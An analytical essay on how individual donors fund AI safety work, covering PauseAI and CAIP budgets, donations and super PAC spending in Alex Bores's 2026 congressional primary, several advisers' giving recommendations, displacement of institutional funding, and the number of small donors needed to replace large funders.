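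PauseAI US started on individual gifts of about $400 to $10,000. A gift of $10,000 would have funded CAIP for just over two days, but it can support much more work in a group made up mostly of volunteers. PauseAI US applied to SFF's main round in 2024, did not receive a grant, and appealed to individuals. It was still seeking money in late summer 2025. By then it had more than 15 local groups, which held public meetings and taught people how to contact their representatives. It had also met federal and state policymakers more than 100 times, about a quarter of CAIP's total, which suggests that staffers do not always refuse to discuss a pause.

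PauseAI Global, which coordinates the international movement, has disclosed about €715,000 of income since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, gave €422,961 of this in 2025. PauseAI Global pays volunteers stipends of €175 a month, and CAIP's monthly spending would have covered more than 600 of these stipends.

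PauseAI UK had no money for the period after mid-2026. The large grant to PauseAI Global evidently did not make every national group secure.

CAIP and PauseAI Global depended on a single institution to a similar degree:

| | CAIP, 12 months to May 2025 | PauseAI Global, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $545,000 | about €715,000 |
| Largest institution | SFF, $288,000 (53%) | Future of Life Institute, €422,961 (59%) |
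| Everyone else | $257,000, of which one donor gave $250,000 | about €292,000 |

The difference in their costs better explains why CAIP closed and PauseAI didn't, since concentrated funding does not explain it. CAIP needed lobbyists, policy experts and a communications director together, and losing any of them made the others less effective. PauseAI can lose paid staff and still have local groups that hold meetings and protests. The €292,000 that PauseAI Global received from other sources would have paid 46 volunteers' stipends for three years, and nothing else. A volunteer movement of that size would get much less done, but it could grow again when money returned. CAIP, by contrast, began losing its contacts in Congress as soon as its staff left.

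PauseAI can't simply replace CAIP, however. Its local volunteers can tell a representative that voters are worried, but few can draft a bill or follow it through a committee. Small donors can more easily sustain volunteer advocacy than professional lobbying, which needs large donors or many more small ones than CAIP had.

### Whether small donors make an advocate more legitimate

Advocates often say that small gifts have value beyond the money because they show public support. The Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety bills in state legislatures, told prospective donors that it particularly wanted more individuals to give, in any amount, to show broad support. A government relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe made a similar point about CAIP. Press coverage in Politico and elsewhere had tied AI safety groups to their wealthy funders, which made political work riskier for those funders,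 and small donations might help offset this.

Legislators care whom an advocate represents. Congressional offices asked CAIP pointed questions about this, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. CAIP responded by looking for constituents rather than donors. It brought students to Washington from around the country, expanded its network to 25 colleges and began approaching associations of teachers, social workers and firefighters. It got its 406 meetings with almost no money from small donors. Green-Lowe also thought press coverage of AI safety groups had become friendlier, and credited the time his staff had spent getting to know journalists.

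The number of donors alone is unlikely to impress Congress. If MIRI's 350 donors all lived in the United States and were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, most representatives would have at most one. A representative probably cares more about a dozen constituents who come to a local meeting than about several hundred donors elsewhere. PauseAI's local groups can bring constituents to such meetings whether or not those people have ever donated.

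Small donors could better protect an advocacy group from the charge that it speaks for a rich patron. PauseAI Global is vulnerable to this charge because an opponent could trace most of its income to the Future of Life Institute, and from there to Vitalik Buterin, who made the institute a very large gift. The movement existed for two years before the 2025 grant, so the opponent could not fairly call its volunteers fake, but could reasonably ask whether PauseAI Global would criticise the institute or oppose a law the institute supported.

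That conflict may never arise, because the institute already wants much of what PauseAI wants. A funder that disliked protests would be more likely to ask for changes. PauseAI Global would be safer if it spent the grant on temporary projects and paid for its permanent work with smaller gifts, because it could then refuse a request from the institute without having to close.

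## Individual contributions to election campaigns: the case of Alex Bores

No outside donor may supply most of the money for a congressional campaign, as one institution legally could for PauseAI Global. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) caps an individual's gifts to a federal candidate at $3,500 per election (*Contribution limits for 2025–2026*). The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give $7,000 in all (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). Charities may not give anything. A candidate who wants to raise $1 million from individuals for a primary therefore needs at least 286 donors. The same limit applies to direct gifts from wealthy donors such as Dustin Moskovitz.

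Rich donors can get around the cap through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate. However, a super PAC can't pay the campaign's staff, and its advertisements may not say what the candidate would like. In Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026), the political strategist Brendan Steinhauser says candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before outside groups start spending. (Transformer covers AI policy, and Coefficient is its main donor.)

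Direct gifts from many people should therefore be unusually valuable in elections. In 2026, AI safety donors tried them on a large scale in New York's 12th congressional district.

### The appeal to AI safety donors

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former software engineer, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a safety plan and report dangerous incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The version that became law in December 2025 was much weaker.

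On October 20, 2025, Bores announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, in a district where the winner of the Democratic primary was practically certain to win the seat. The same day, Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025), which urged readers to give the full $7,000. Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning, well below the chance he gave Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler.

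Neyman estimated the effect of a donation in four steps:

- About 90,000 people would vote, and there was a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.
- An extra vote would cost about $300 in advertising. Another $300,000 would thus bring 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or one point for every $190,000.
- Money given on launch day was worth 2.5 times as much, because a large first total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. This cut the cost of a point to $75,000.
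- Successful fundraising might provoke the AI industry to spend more against him. Neyman took off 10 percent for this, which brought the cost to about $85,000.

A $7,000 gift on launch day would then raise Bores's chances of winning by about 0.08 percentage points, which means it would have a roughly 1-in-1,200 chance of deciding the race.

The second $3,500 was for the general election, and donors would get it back if Bores lost the primary. Neyman still thought it was a bargain. He estimated that at least half of an early gift's value came from showing that the campaign was strong, and that donors had an 80 percent chance of getting the money back, so they would have at least half the effect for a fifth of the expected cost. This no longer held after March 31, 2026, the end of the last quarter that campaigns had to report before the primary, and he then recommended giving only $3,500.

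The value of winning was much harder to estimate. Neyman guessed that wise rather than unwise government decisions would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounted for a tenth of this, and that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of 1 in 5,000. That is 200 micro-dooms, a unit one grant manager had suggested for comparing lobbying groups, or two micro-dooms for each $85,000.

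In December Neyman wrote that, given his own views, a donation to Bores did about 25 times as much good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund. That figure depends on his guess about Congress, which nobody can test. One reader noted that Bores had called safety "the pro-innovation position" and worried that he might support modest rules but not a pause in AI development.

The electoral half of the calculation is easier to check. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, found its structure reasonable but replaced most of the single figures with ranges. He was 50 percent confident that one percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000, much wider than Neyman's range of $40,000 to $170,000 for launch day. The main source of uncertainty was the price of a vote, which Neyman had based partly on numbers that experts mention casually. Dickens found no better estimate in a quick search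 of the research.

### Who gave to the campaign

Bores raised about $1.2 million around his launch, compared with the $683,000 that one rival, Erik Bottcher, raised on his first day. At least 172 people must have contributed to Bores, even if each gave $7,000. He led the field in fundraising at the start of 2026, when City & State (2026) reported that more than $260,000 of his money had come from addresses in the district. Three quarters of his donations came from outside New York State, many from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* (2026).

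FEC filings list donors' employers but not their reasons for giving. Transformer used these filings to count $186,000 in donations to Bores from Anthropic employees by the end of March. That equals about 53 gifts of $3,500, their median gift to any campaign. Employees of Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and several research groups also gave their own money. Employees of AI companies had given Bores more than $450,000 by the primary.

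This method misses AI safety donors who work in other fields and includes AI company employees who may have liked Bores for other reasons. The campaign knew more, because Neyman's donation link contained a code showing that the donor had come from an AI safety appeal. A candidate could therefore see how much this group of voters and donors mattered to his finances, though no member could give very much.

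Most of these people were not small donors in the everyday sense. Anthropic employees who donated to campaigns gave an average of more than $12,500 each, spread over several candidates. The cap makes a campaign depend on many people who can afford to give $3,500 rather than $50.

### The super PACs

In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, named Bores as its main target. Other groups then spent heavily to defend him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* (2026) gives the following totals:

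| Spender | Main backers | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network, which Anthropic indirectly funds | over $13M | support Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | $3.3M | support Bores |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | $2.5M | support Bores |
| Leading the Future | investment firm a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, AI company Perplexity | over $8M | oppose Bores |
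| Michael Bloomberg | former mayor of New York | at least $10M | support Lasher |

Super PACs concerned with AI safety together spent more than $19 million on Bores's behalf, about 16 times what he had raised around his launch and more than 40 times what employees of AI companies gave him directly.

The super PACs also needed very few donors. The Campaign Finance Dashboard, an unofficial compilation of FEC data, showed that one super PAC supporting only Bores had raised $1.2 million by mid-June. It listed four donors, but two of them were the same person, the Anthropic researcher Daniel Ziegler, under different versions of his name. Bores's campaign would have needed at least 344 donors to raise as much for the primary.

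A few rich people could replace hundreds of ordinary donors, though with a less useful kind of money. Their spending also reduced the value of everyone else's gifts. By April, according to Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), so much money was going into the race that $3,500 would win Bores about five votes, down from the twelve Neyman had originally expected. The gift would raise Bores's chance of winning by little more than 0.01 percentage points, about a quarter of its effect on launch day. The loss of the early-money bonus caused part of this drop, which a closer race partly offset.

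Neyman had expected Leading the Future to spend perhaps $2 million if Bores's fundraising led it to enter the race, but it spent four times that. Neyman came to believe its attacks had helped Bores, because journalists across the country wrote about the AI billionaires trying to stop him. He raised his estimate of Bores's chances to 30 percent.

The outside money led opponents to accuse Bores of being beholden to billionaires. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), a critic of the technology industry said the fight mirrored the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Several hundred individual donors could do little to change that impression because super PACs were paying for most of the advertising.

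### What the defeat says about the gifts

Lasher won the primary on June 23, 2026 with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. If turnout was about 90,000, as Neyman had assumed, Bores lost by roughly 3,600 votes. At Neyman's April estimate of $700 per vote, closing that gap would have cost another $2.5 million, or 720 more donations of $3,500 each.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because each extra dollar wins fewer votes than the one before. At $700 per vote, the $19 million of outside spending would have brought Bores about 27,000 of the roughly 31,500 votes he would have received at that turnout. It seems very unlikely that he would have received only 4,500 votes without it.

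The defeat doesn't show that Neyman's appeal was a mistake. He had told donors that Bores would probably lose. In the simplest version of his model, every winning margin from zero to 30 points was equally likely, so a four-point margin was closer than 87 percent of that range. But it was still too wide for any one person's gift to change the result, and even a hundred more gifts at the April rate would have added only about 500 votes.

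Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. His early fundraising probably helped make him a serious candidate, although the attacks on him and the publicity they brought may have mattered more.

Bores's defeat also did political damage. Neyman had heard from people working on AI policy in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid supporting AI safety, in case Leading the Future attacked them too. He thought the group could take credit for the defeat even if its advertisements had not caused it. However, the group's public statement afterwards was subdued. The industry also could not rely on Lasher's support, since he promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company and supports a national moratorium on building data centres.

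In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC backed by technology workers, had less than $400,000 on hand. It would take nearly 8,900 donors giving $3,500 each to match the pro-industry group's $31 million.

### Objections to giving

Some people worry that donations like these will turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. The seat would stay Democratic whoever won the primary, so donations affected only which Democrat held it. But Bores also campaigned on limiting presidential power, and in his concession speech he linked Leading the Future's funders to Donald Trump. A Republican legislator might reasonably conclude that AI safety researchers are political opponents. Donors can reduce this risk by also supporting Republicans who favour regulation, as the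 Public First network does through a separate super PAC.

Donating also carries a career risk, because political gifts are public record. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was illegally rejecting some job applicants because of their political donations. Marcus Abramovitch, the Manifund regrantor, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that hardly anyone looks up such records and that a gift to Bores would be easy to defend. Another forum member had heard from people in government that the administration did check. Abramovitch then softened his claim slightly, but still thought people overestimated their chances of ever working for it.

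Neyman compared the benefit of giving with the risk to a donor's chances of getting a federal job. Let *p* be the probability that a donor will seek such a job, and *r* the good they would do in it as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. He guessed that a record of giving to Democrats had a 10 percent chance of keeping a technical researcher who sought one from getting it, so the expected loss is 0.1 × *p* × *r*. He put the benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores, and similar amounts to the few comparable candidates likely to appear later, at 0.002 on the same scale. Giving is therefore worthwhile if *p* × *r* is below 2 percent, or below 1 percent for policy researchers, who he thought faced twice the risk.

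A technical researcher with a 10 percent chance of seeking a federal job, who would do 3 percent as much good there as Bores in Congress, has a *p* × *r* of 0.3 percent and should give $7,000. But the limit is lower for smaller gifts. For someone giving $500 it is 0.14 percent, so the same researcher should give nothing. Neyman therefore advised most AI safety researchers with no recent record of giving to Democrats against gifts of around $250. This makes the case for giving weakest for small donors, even though campaigns need large numbers of people.

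Large donors can sometimes avoid this exposure. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation, passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one quarter. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026) criticised the organisation for not disclosing its donors.

Finally, Neyman argues that the seat is valuable enough to justify a gift that can feel pointless because it has one chance in 1,200 of changing the result. He adds that donors have more influence together. He calculates that a hundred people each giving $7,000 on launch day would have raised Bores's chances by about eight percentage points, or somewhat less with diminishing returns. His estimate assumes that campaign money wins votes at all, which some political scientists doubt. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns a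 candidate who lost a congressional primary in 2022 despite about $13 million of spending.

People who can't give $3,500, or aren't allowed to because they aren't citizens or permanent residents, may be able to help more with their time. Neyman guessed that calling strangers or knocking on doors would win one vote for every five to ten hours, while talking to acquaintances in the district might win one an hour. A volunteer who knew enough voters there could do as much in five hours as a $3,500 donation did in April.

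## Advice on where individuals should give

Unlike Neyman's appeal for Bores, most advice to AI safety donors covers many organisations, and it includes much less calculation. The advisers range from a website for newcomers to evaluators and grantmakers who work for the large funders. Their recommendations often differ, mainly because they disagree about how far a donor should trust professional grantmakers.

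### Delegating to a pooled fund

AISafety.com, an information site for people entering the field, sorts the advice in its *Donation guide* (2025, last updated June 12) by the size of the gift and the time the donor can spend. It directs people with up to $1,000 and no more than an hour to a pooled fund, whose managers choose grants on behalf of many donors. With up to 50 hours, donors can also back a specific project, browse Manifund, or give the money to someone whose judgement they trust. The site advises people who give regularly to study the field and look for projects that busy grantmakers miss, and suggests that the most committed might fund their own work on AI safety. It also suggests donor lotteries, although Giving What We Can had announced the end of its lottery two months before the guide's update.

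AISafety.com argues that experienced grantmakers know of more good projects than they can fund, so a donor in a hurry does better by giving to them than by guessing which projects to support. Its example is the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which began as a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's process shows how a pooled fund decides. It estimated that an applicant needed an hour or two to write a proposal and that a manager spent between ten minutes and ten hours evaluating it. The managers then averaged their scores.

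Suppose a fund's five managers score projects out of ten and fund those that average at least six. A project scoring 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6 averages 6.6 and is funded. One scoring 10, 10, 3, 3 and 2 averages 5.6 and is rejected, even though two managers think it outstanding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) might well support the second project, because one or two enthusiastic evaluators can be enough there. A small donor who wants to support projects that divide evaluators should therefore be wary of funds that average scores.

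The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $37,000 in the sixteen months to April 2023, before the fund shrank, so a $2,000 gift paid for about a twentieth of a grant.

Outside assessments of these funds are limited. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz gave the Long-Term Future Fund his lowest confidence rating, though he considers even that high praise. He saw "at least a decent hit rate" in its list of grants, but didn't know whether the process favoured insiders or whether the fund's marginal grants were much worse than its average ones. The second question matters more to new donors because their money pays for the marginal grants. He had high confidence in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, partly because other SFF evaluators admired the judgement of its leader, Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive of the Center for AI Policy. He did not report checking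 the results of a sample of either fund's grants.

The choice between the Long-Term Future Fund (now the Transformative AI Fund) and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund matters less now, because each planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If a donor splits a gift between them for variety, the same evaluators may direct much of both halves.

### Looking for what large funders miss

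One of SFF's evaluators in 2024 wrote an essay urging individuals to look beyond the main funders' choices. The evaluator pointed to work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, organisations that often depended on Good Ventures for 80 percent of their money, and new projects needing less than $250,000 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had too few staff to notice. Individuals could fund these new projects first and pass the successful ones on to Open Philanthropy.

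The evaluator thought a gift could do somewhat more good than Good Ventures' own grants because it would reduce an organisation's dependence on one donor. For a small donor, this effect is tiny. If an organisation has a budget of $2 million and gets $1.6 million from Good Ventures, another $2,000 reduces Good Ventures' share from 80 to 79.9 percent. Hundreds of donors together, or one person with $200,000, could make a difference.

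The evaluator also predicted that new donors would fill the most urgent funding gaps within a couple of years. This has partly come true, though much of the new money came from Moskovitz himself, who has since given $10 million to MIRI and joined SFF's main round. The best opportunities of 2024 may no longer need small donors, so anyone following the essay now should check a recipient's current finances.

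Zvi has a different reason for looking elsewhere, which is adverse selection. Excellent projects that are easy to explain to institutions have probably already found funders, so the easily explained projects still asking for money are likely to be worse than average. A donor can avoid this problem by knowing why a project lacks money, for example because its founder is a friend who hasn't told anyone else about it. Zvi therefore advises people to use their personal knowledge and to especially favor good work that doesn't fit a large funder's criteria.

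Most people with $2,000 don't know such a project. Zvi considers a fund or a Manifund regrantor reasonable for them, even though he refused to support any such intermediary when he was evaluating for SFF. He could send SFF's money straight to good projects, but a small donor would have to find them first. He also warns small donors against spending so long on research that they give nothing.

Coefficient's staff see its applications and know its restrictions, so they are well placed to say what it misses. In *Suggestions for individual donors from Coefficient Giving*, they recommend organisations across several causes, including housing reform. Peter Favaloro and the rest of the technical AI safety team chose METR.

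A member of the organisation's AI governance team had earlier argued, in a personal capacity, that people who consider AI the most pressing problem should also give their own money to it. Several senior colleagues disagreed. People in the field often give to other causes to hedge against being wrong, to show that they care about more than AI, or to keep up their morale.

The governance specialist replied that hedging makes more sense for a foundation or a whole movement than for one person. Few people would split their career among part-time jobs in different causes, and giving also benefits from specialised knowledge. A foundation that puts hundreds of millions of dollars into one cause uses up the best opportunities there, but someone with $2,000 does not. This argument applies only to choosing a cause, so someone who accepts it may still not know which AI safety organisation is best.

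### Dickens's case for a pause

Michael Dickens, who also checked Neyman's estimate for Bores, reviewed 28 organisations himself for *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), spending an hour or two on each. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 each to PauseAI Global and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests how the public responds to messages about AI risk.

He chose policy over technical research because he doubted that researchers would learn to control superintelligent AI in time. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Extra money changes the outcome only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of the cost.

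That chance depends heavily on how uncertain the guesses are. Suppose the ratio of cost to spending has a median of 100 and its logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. A 1 percent increase in spending raises the chance of success by roughly 0.01 × φ(ln 100/*s*)/*s*, where φ is the standard normal density. This increase is about 1 in 4,300 if one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, and about 1 in 1.8 million if it corresponds to a factor of three. Two people with the same best guesses can therefore disagree by a factor of about 400 on the value of giving to research.

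In Dickens's rough model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic figures, it was more than a thousand times as cost-effective, but research came out ahead if the chance of solving the problem without government action was close to 50%. He admitted that he had chosen policy before building the model. The model explains his view but gives a sceptical donor little new reason to share it.

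One reader objected that campaigns against AI companies could backfire. The companies' decisions might matter most during a period of rapid progress, when they must choose how many of their AI systems to assign to safety research. They might assign fewer if they saw safety advocates as enemies. The reader also thought Dickens had overlooked people who first gained influence inside an institution and then used it to do a lot of good. Dickens said this had made him less certain.

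In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), written a year later, Dickens still favoured a pause, which he called a bad plan but less bad than the others. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He found better evidence than he expected that peaceful protests work, though it came from nationwide protests much larger than PauseAI's. He also valued the group's letter-writing campaigns to Congress, which he thought nobody else was running, and noted that no grantmaker supported the group.

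His choice also reflected where he kept his money. Most of it was in a donor-advised fund, which can't pay political groups, so he compared charities first. Among groups without tax-deductible status, he tentatively favoured ControlAI, which campaigns for an international treaty on superintelligence, but he had too many questions to recommend any of them. A donor with $2,000 in a bank account can consider ControlAI too. An American who takes the standard deduction and pays a 22 percent marginal rate would lose at most $220 in tax relief by giving the $2,000 to ControlAI instead of a charity, because only $1,000 of the gift would have been deductible.

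### Ranking projects by their donors

GiveWiki collects records of past donations and scores each donor, based partly on later evaluations of the projects they supported. It then ranks current projects by how much support they have from high-scoring donors. A project backed by one donor with a score of 10, for example, ranks above one backed by five donors with scores of 1. Donors can use this ranking instead of delegating to one expert or investigating each organisation.

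GiveWiki's ranking for the 2023 giving season used the records of 220 donors and covered 88 projects. The top three were FAR.AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the Alignment Research Center, with scores of 212 or 213. Nineteen other projects scored at least 186, and the organisers thought the tenth project was probably hardly worse than the first. When projects are that close, a donor should choose the one that most needs money, but the site had too little data to take this into account.

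Most of the data came from public records, including the grants of Open Philanthropy, SFF, and the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds. Only 36 donors had supplied their own donation histories. GiveWiki's organisers acknowledged that the top three mainly reflected professional grantmakers' preferences. For donors who wanted something less conventional, they suggested three projects that scored 209 with little or no professional support, including the Center on Long-Term Risk.

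Dickens would have rejected at least one of the top three, the Simon Institute, which works on United Nations policy. He said he might support it only if he had a lot more money, because most of its work seemed to have little to do with human extinction.

### A donor with $2,000 and three hours

Suppose a donor with no contacts in the field has $2,000 to give and three hours to decide. If their time is worth $50 an hour, the research costs $150, so it needs to make the gift at least 7.5 percent more effective. The donor follows each adviser in turn:

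| Adviser | Likely recipient | Use of the three hours | What the donor has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com | AI Risk Mitigation Fund | comparing funds, browsing Manifund | fund managers choose better than a newcomer |
| SFF evaluator | a group that Good Ventures won't fund, such as Lightcone | contacting two or three groups and asking about criticisms | large funders leave good groups short of money |
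| Coefficient's technical team | METR | reading about METR | Coefficient's staff know where outside money helps |
| Dickens | PauseAI US | checking his argument | a pause is more promising than research |
| GiveWiki | FAR.AI | finding out whether it needs money | donors with good records will choose well again |
| Zvi | Lightcone | looking for a project the donor knows personally | his judgement is sound despite his ties to Lightcone |

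AISafety.com's advice for gifts up to $1,000 mostly applies to a gift of $2,000 too. Zvi would prefer that the donor choose a project they know well, but this donor doesn't know one. When someone asks him where to send a dollar, he names Lightcone.

PauseAI US put its yearly budget at $440,000 in its appeal *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, so a $2,000 donation would fund it for about forty hours. Lightcone needed about $2 million from donors for 2026, so the same donation would cover less than nine hours there. This doesn't make PauseAI US the better choice, because the value of an hour's work may differ greatly between organisations.

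Advisers disagree mainly about how donors should interpret professional grantmakers' approval. AISafety.com and GiveWiki treat it as a reason to give. The SFF evaluator looks for good organisations that professionals can't support. In 2024, Dickens's rule of thumb was to avoid anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he distrusted its judgement on AI policy. He later told a reader that he took its support as weak to moderate evidence against an organisation.

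Three hours of research won't settle this question. Dickens spent 28 to 56 hours on his 2024 review, and at $50 an hour his time would have cost $1,400 to $2,800. That is a small fraction of $40,000 but about as much as this donor's entire gift. A small donor can read his review for free, but must then either accept his views about AI or work out which of his conclusions hold without them.

### Displacement

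A gift that displaces another funder's money isn't necessarily wasted, because that funder can spend the money it saves elsewhere. Suppose a donor gives *g* dollars and another funder cuts its grant by a fraction *d* of that amount. If a dollar does *v* units of good at the recipient and *w* units at the funder's next choice, the gift does *g* × [(1 − *d*)*v* + *dw*] units of good.

Take an organisation where a dollar does 1.5 units of good, and a funder whose next choice does 1 unit per dollar:

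- If the funder supports the organisation and cuts its grant by 80 cents for each outside dollar, the gift does 1.1 units per dollar.
- If the funder can't support the organisation for reasons unrelated to its quality, there is no displacement and the gift does the full 1.5 units.
- If the funder has correctly rejected a different organisation, where a dollar does only 0.8 units, there is again no displacement but the gift does only 0.8 units.

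A funder's refusal is useful to a donor only if the donor knows the reason. Good Ventures' exclusion of Lightcone is more encouraging than CAIP's eight rejections, because Coefficient's staff rated Lightcone's work highly, while several funders doubted CAIP's. Donations to GiveWiki's top projects are more likely to displace institutional money, since those projects ranked highly mostly because institutions already funded them.

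Dickens's fourth choice in 2024, Palisade Research, shows how hard displacement is to predict. Dickens had tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's grantees, but after he published his list, an Open Philanthropy employee commented that it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade. Some gifts from his readers may have reduced what Open Philanthropy later thought Palisade needed. But SFF promised Palisade up to $928,000 in matching money in 2025, so other gifts may have brought in more than they displaced.

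Matching funds can also go to gifts that donors would have made anyway. Richard Ngo, a Manifund regrantor, reported in *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) that he gave $100,000 to Lightcone without knowing that SFF would match it. At SFF's rate of 12.5 percent, the match was worth up to $12,500 to Lightcone.

Zvi thinks that donors can worry too much about whether their gifts displace other funding. If everyone wants to pay only for work that would otherwise stop, organisations have a reason to put their best work at risk. Suppose a charity has $100,000 and two projects that cost $100,000 each, one essential and one optional. If it spends its own money on the optional project and tells donors that the essential one will close without them, it can raise more than if it had funded the essential one itself. He therefore recommends some giving to people who have already done exceptional work, even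 if they could manage without the money.

This is good advice for donors as a group, and the charities' incentives would improve if many people followed it. A single $2,000 gift won't change how charities plan, so a donor who cares only about its direct effect still has reason to look for a real funding gap.

### Conflicts of interest and shared sources

Zvi put his own charity, Balsa Research, first on his 2025 list, followed by his own blog. He also recommended the Center for Applied Rationality, whose board he sits on. Lightcone was his top choice overall, and he disclosed that he publishes on its website, enjoys its events and has known its leaders for years. These connections could have biased him, though they also explain how he knows so much about Lightcone.

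His advice for 2026 involves another conflict of interest. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi (2026) said he had not had time to renew his big list. He instead published Balsa's $650,000 appeal and an update on his other giving that focused on Lightcone Commons. He is a paid evaluator for the platform, so he could earn more if his richer readers join it. At the evaluators' 2 percent rate, he would earn $1,000 for directing another $50,000.

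Another weakness of his list is that it doesn't name the organisations he left out because he considers them a poor use of further money. Readers can't tell whether he rejected an absent organisation, never looked at it, or removed it at its own request.

Dickens disclosed that he had friends at Palisade and METR. He thought he might have ranked Palisade third instead of fourth if he hadn't tried to correct for this. Ngo said he gave to Lightcone and to a research group in Prague mainly because he respected the thinking of their leaders, Oliver Habryka and Jan Kulveit. This reason is useful to readers who trust Ngo's judgement of people, but others cannot check it.

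The advisers also learn from one another. Zvi evaluated for SFF in 2024, as did the person who wrote the essay on funding gaps. Zvi's confidence in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund came partly from fellow evaluators. Dickens trusts SFF more than any other grantmaker, and GiveWiki used SFF's grants as data. If *n* equally reliable opinions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they contain as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Six opinions with a correlation of 0.5 therefore contain less information than two independent ones. Lightcone's appearance on several lists is weaker evidence for giving to it than the number of lists suggests.

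### Whether the advice moved money and picked well

Some evidence suggests that these recommendations change where people give, but it is self-reported. One reader of *Where I Am Donating in 2025* said that Dickens's posts had inspired a large part of almost $30,000 in donations over the previous year. About 70 percent of the money went to AI policy organisations, mainly Palisade. The reader couldn't say where the money would have gone otherwise.

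A reader of the SFF evaluator's essay gave a clearer counterfactual, saying it had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate sooner. This is a hundred times the gift of the donor with $2,000, and it suggests that public advice can have its largest effect through a few rich readers. GiveWiki reported that more than 50 donors with a combined budget of over $700,000 wanted to follow its recommendations, but it did not report how much they gave.

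Checks on whether the advisers picked well are even scarcer. Dickens is unusual in publishing successive reports that readers can compare. His five favourites of 2024 had mixed results over the following year:

- The AI Safety and Governance Fund, his first choice, completed work that he liked. He was less sure about its next project and gave nothing more.
- PauseAI US had no big visible success with its protests, which he had expected, but he came to value its letter-writing campaigns.
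- CAIP ran out of money and closed.
- Palisade won support from both Open Philanthropy and SFF.
- MIRI published a bestseller.

MIRI, which he ranked last of the five, had the most visible success. He wrote in 2024 that its planned book and website did not seem like obviously good ideas. CAIP's closure doesn't prove him wrong to recommend it, because it closed for lack of the donations he was encouraging. His ranking still gave readers little help in predicting which of the five would do well, but five organisations over one year are too few to judge his skill.

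Zvi made a better early pick in SFF's 2024 round. Excluding applications where he had a conflict of interest, the one he most wanted to fund came from the AI Futures Project. In 2025 the project published AI 2027, which he says the US vice president read and took seriously. By the time Zvi published his 2025 list, SFF and private donors had funded the project comfortably, and he told readers it needed no more money for now.

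## How much small donors supply and how much would be needed

The easiest gifts to count are those from the two big fundraisers of December 2025. About 350 people gave MIRI $1,802,437, and Lightcone's donation page showed $1,458,355 by August 2026. The total is $3.26 million, equal to 0.8 percent of the roughly $400 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

The count is too high in some ways. Lightcone's total may include about $162,000 of matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which would reduce the sum to $3.10 million. It also includes at least one gift of $100,000, well above what most people would call a small donation. But the count leaves out individual gifts to PauseAI, Manifund projects, pooled funds, research groups and election campaigns. If those gifts were twice as large as the two fundraisers combined, the total would be just under $10 million,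 still only about 2.4 percent of Coefficient's grants.

### The number of donors needed

The average gift to MIRI was about $5,150. At that average, replacing $400 million a year would take 78,000 donors, more than 220 times as many as MIRI found. A few large gifts pulled MIRI's average up. If the new donors gave $1,000 each, replacing the $400 million would take 400,000 donors.

Funding a single group is a more realistic goal. To raise $1 million a year, a group needs about 1,670 people giving $50 a month, or 194 people giving MIRI's average. A few generous donors can greatly reduce these numbers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions an AI safety researcher who gave $129,000 to political causes in 2025, more than his income that year. Matching him would take 215 people giving $50 a month, but they would be unlikely to all stop at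 once.

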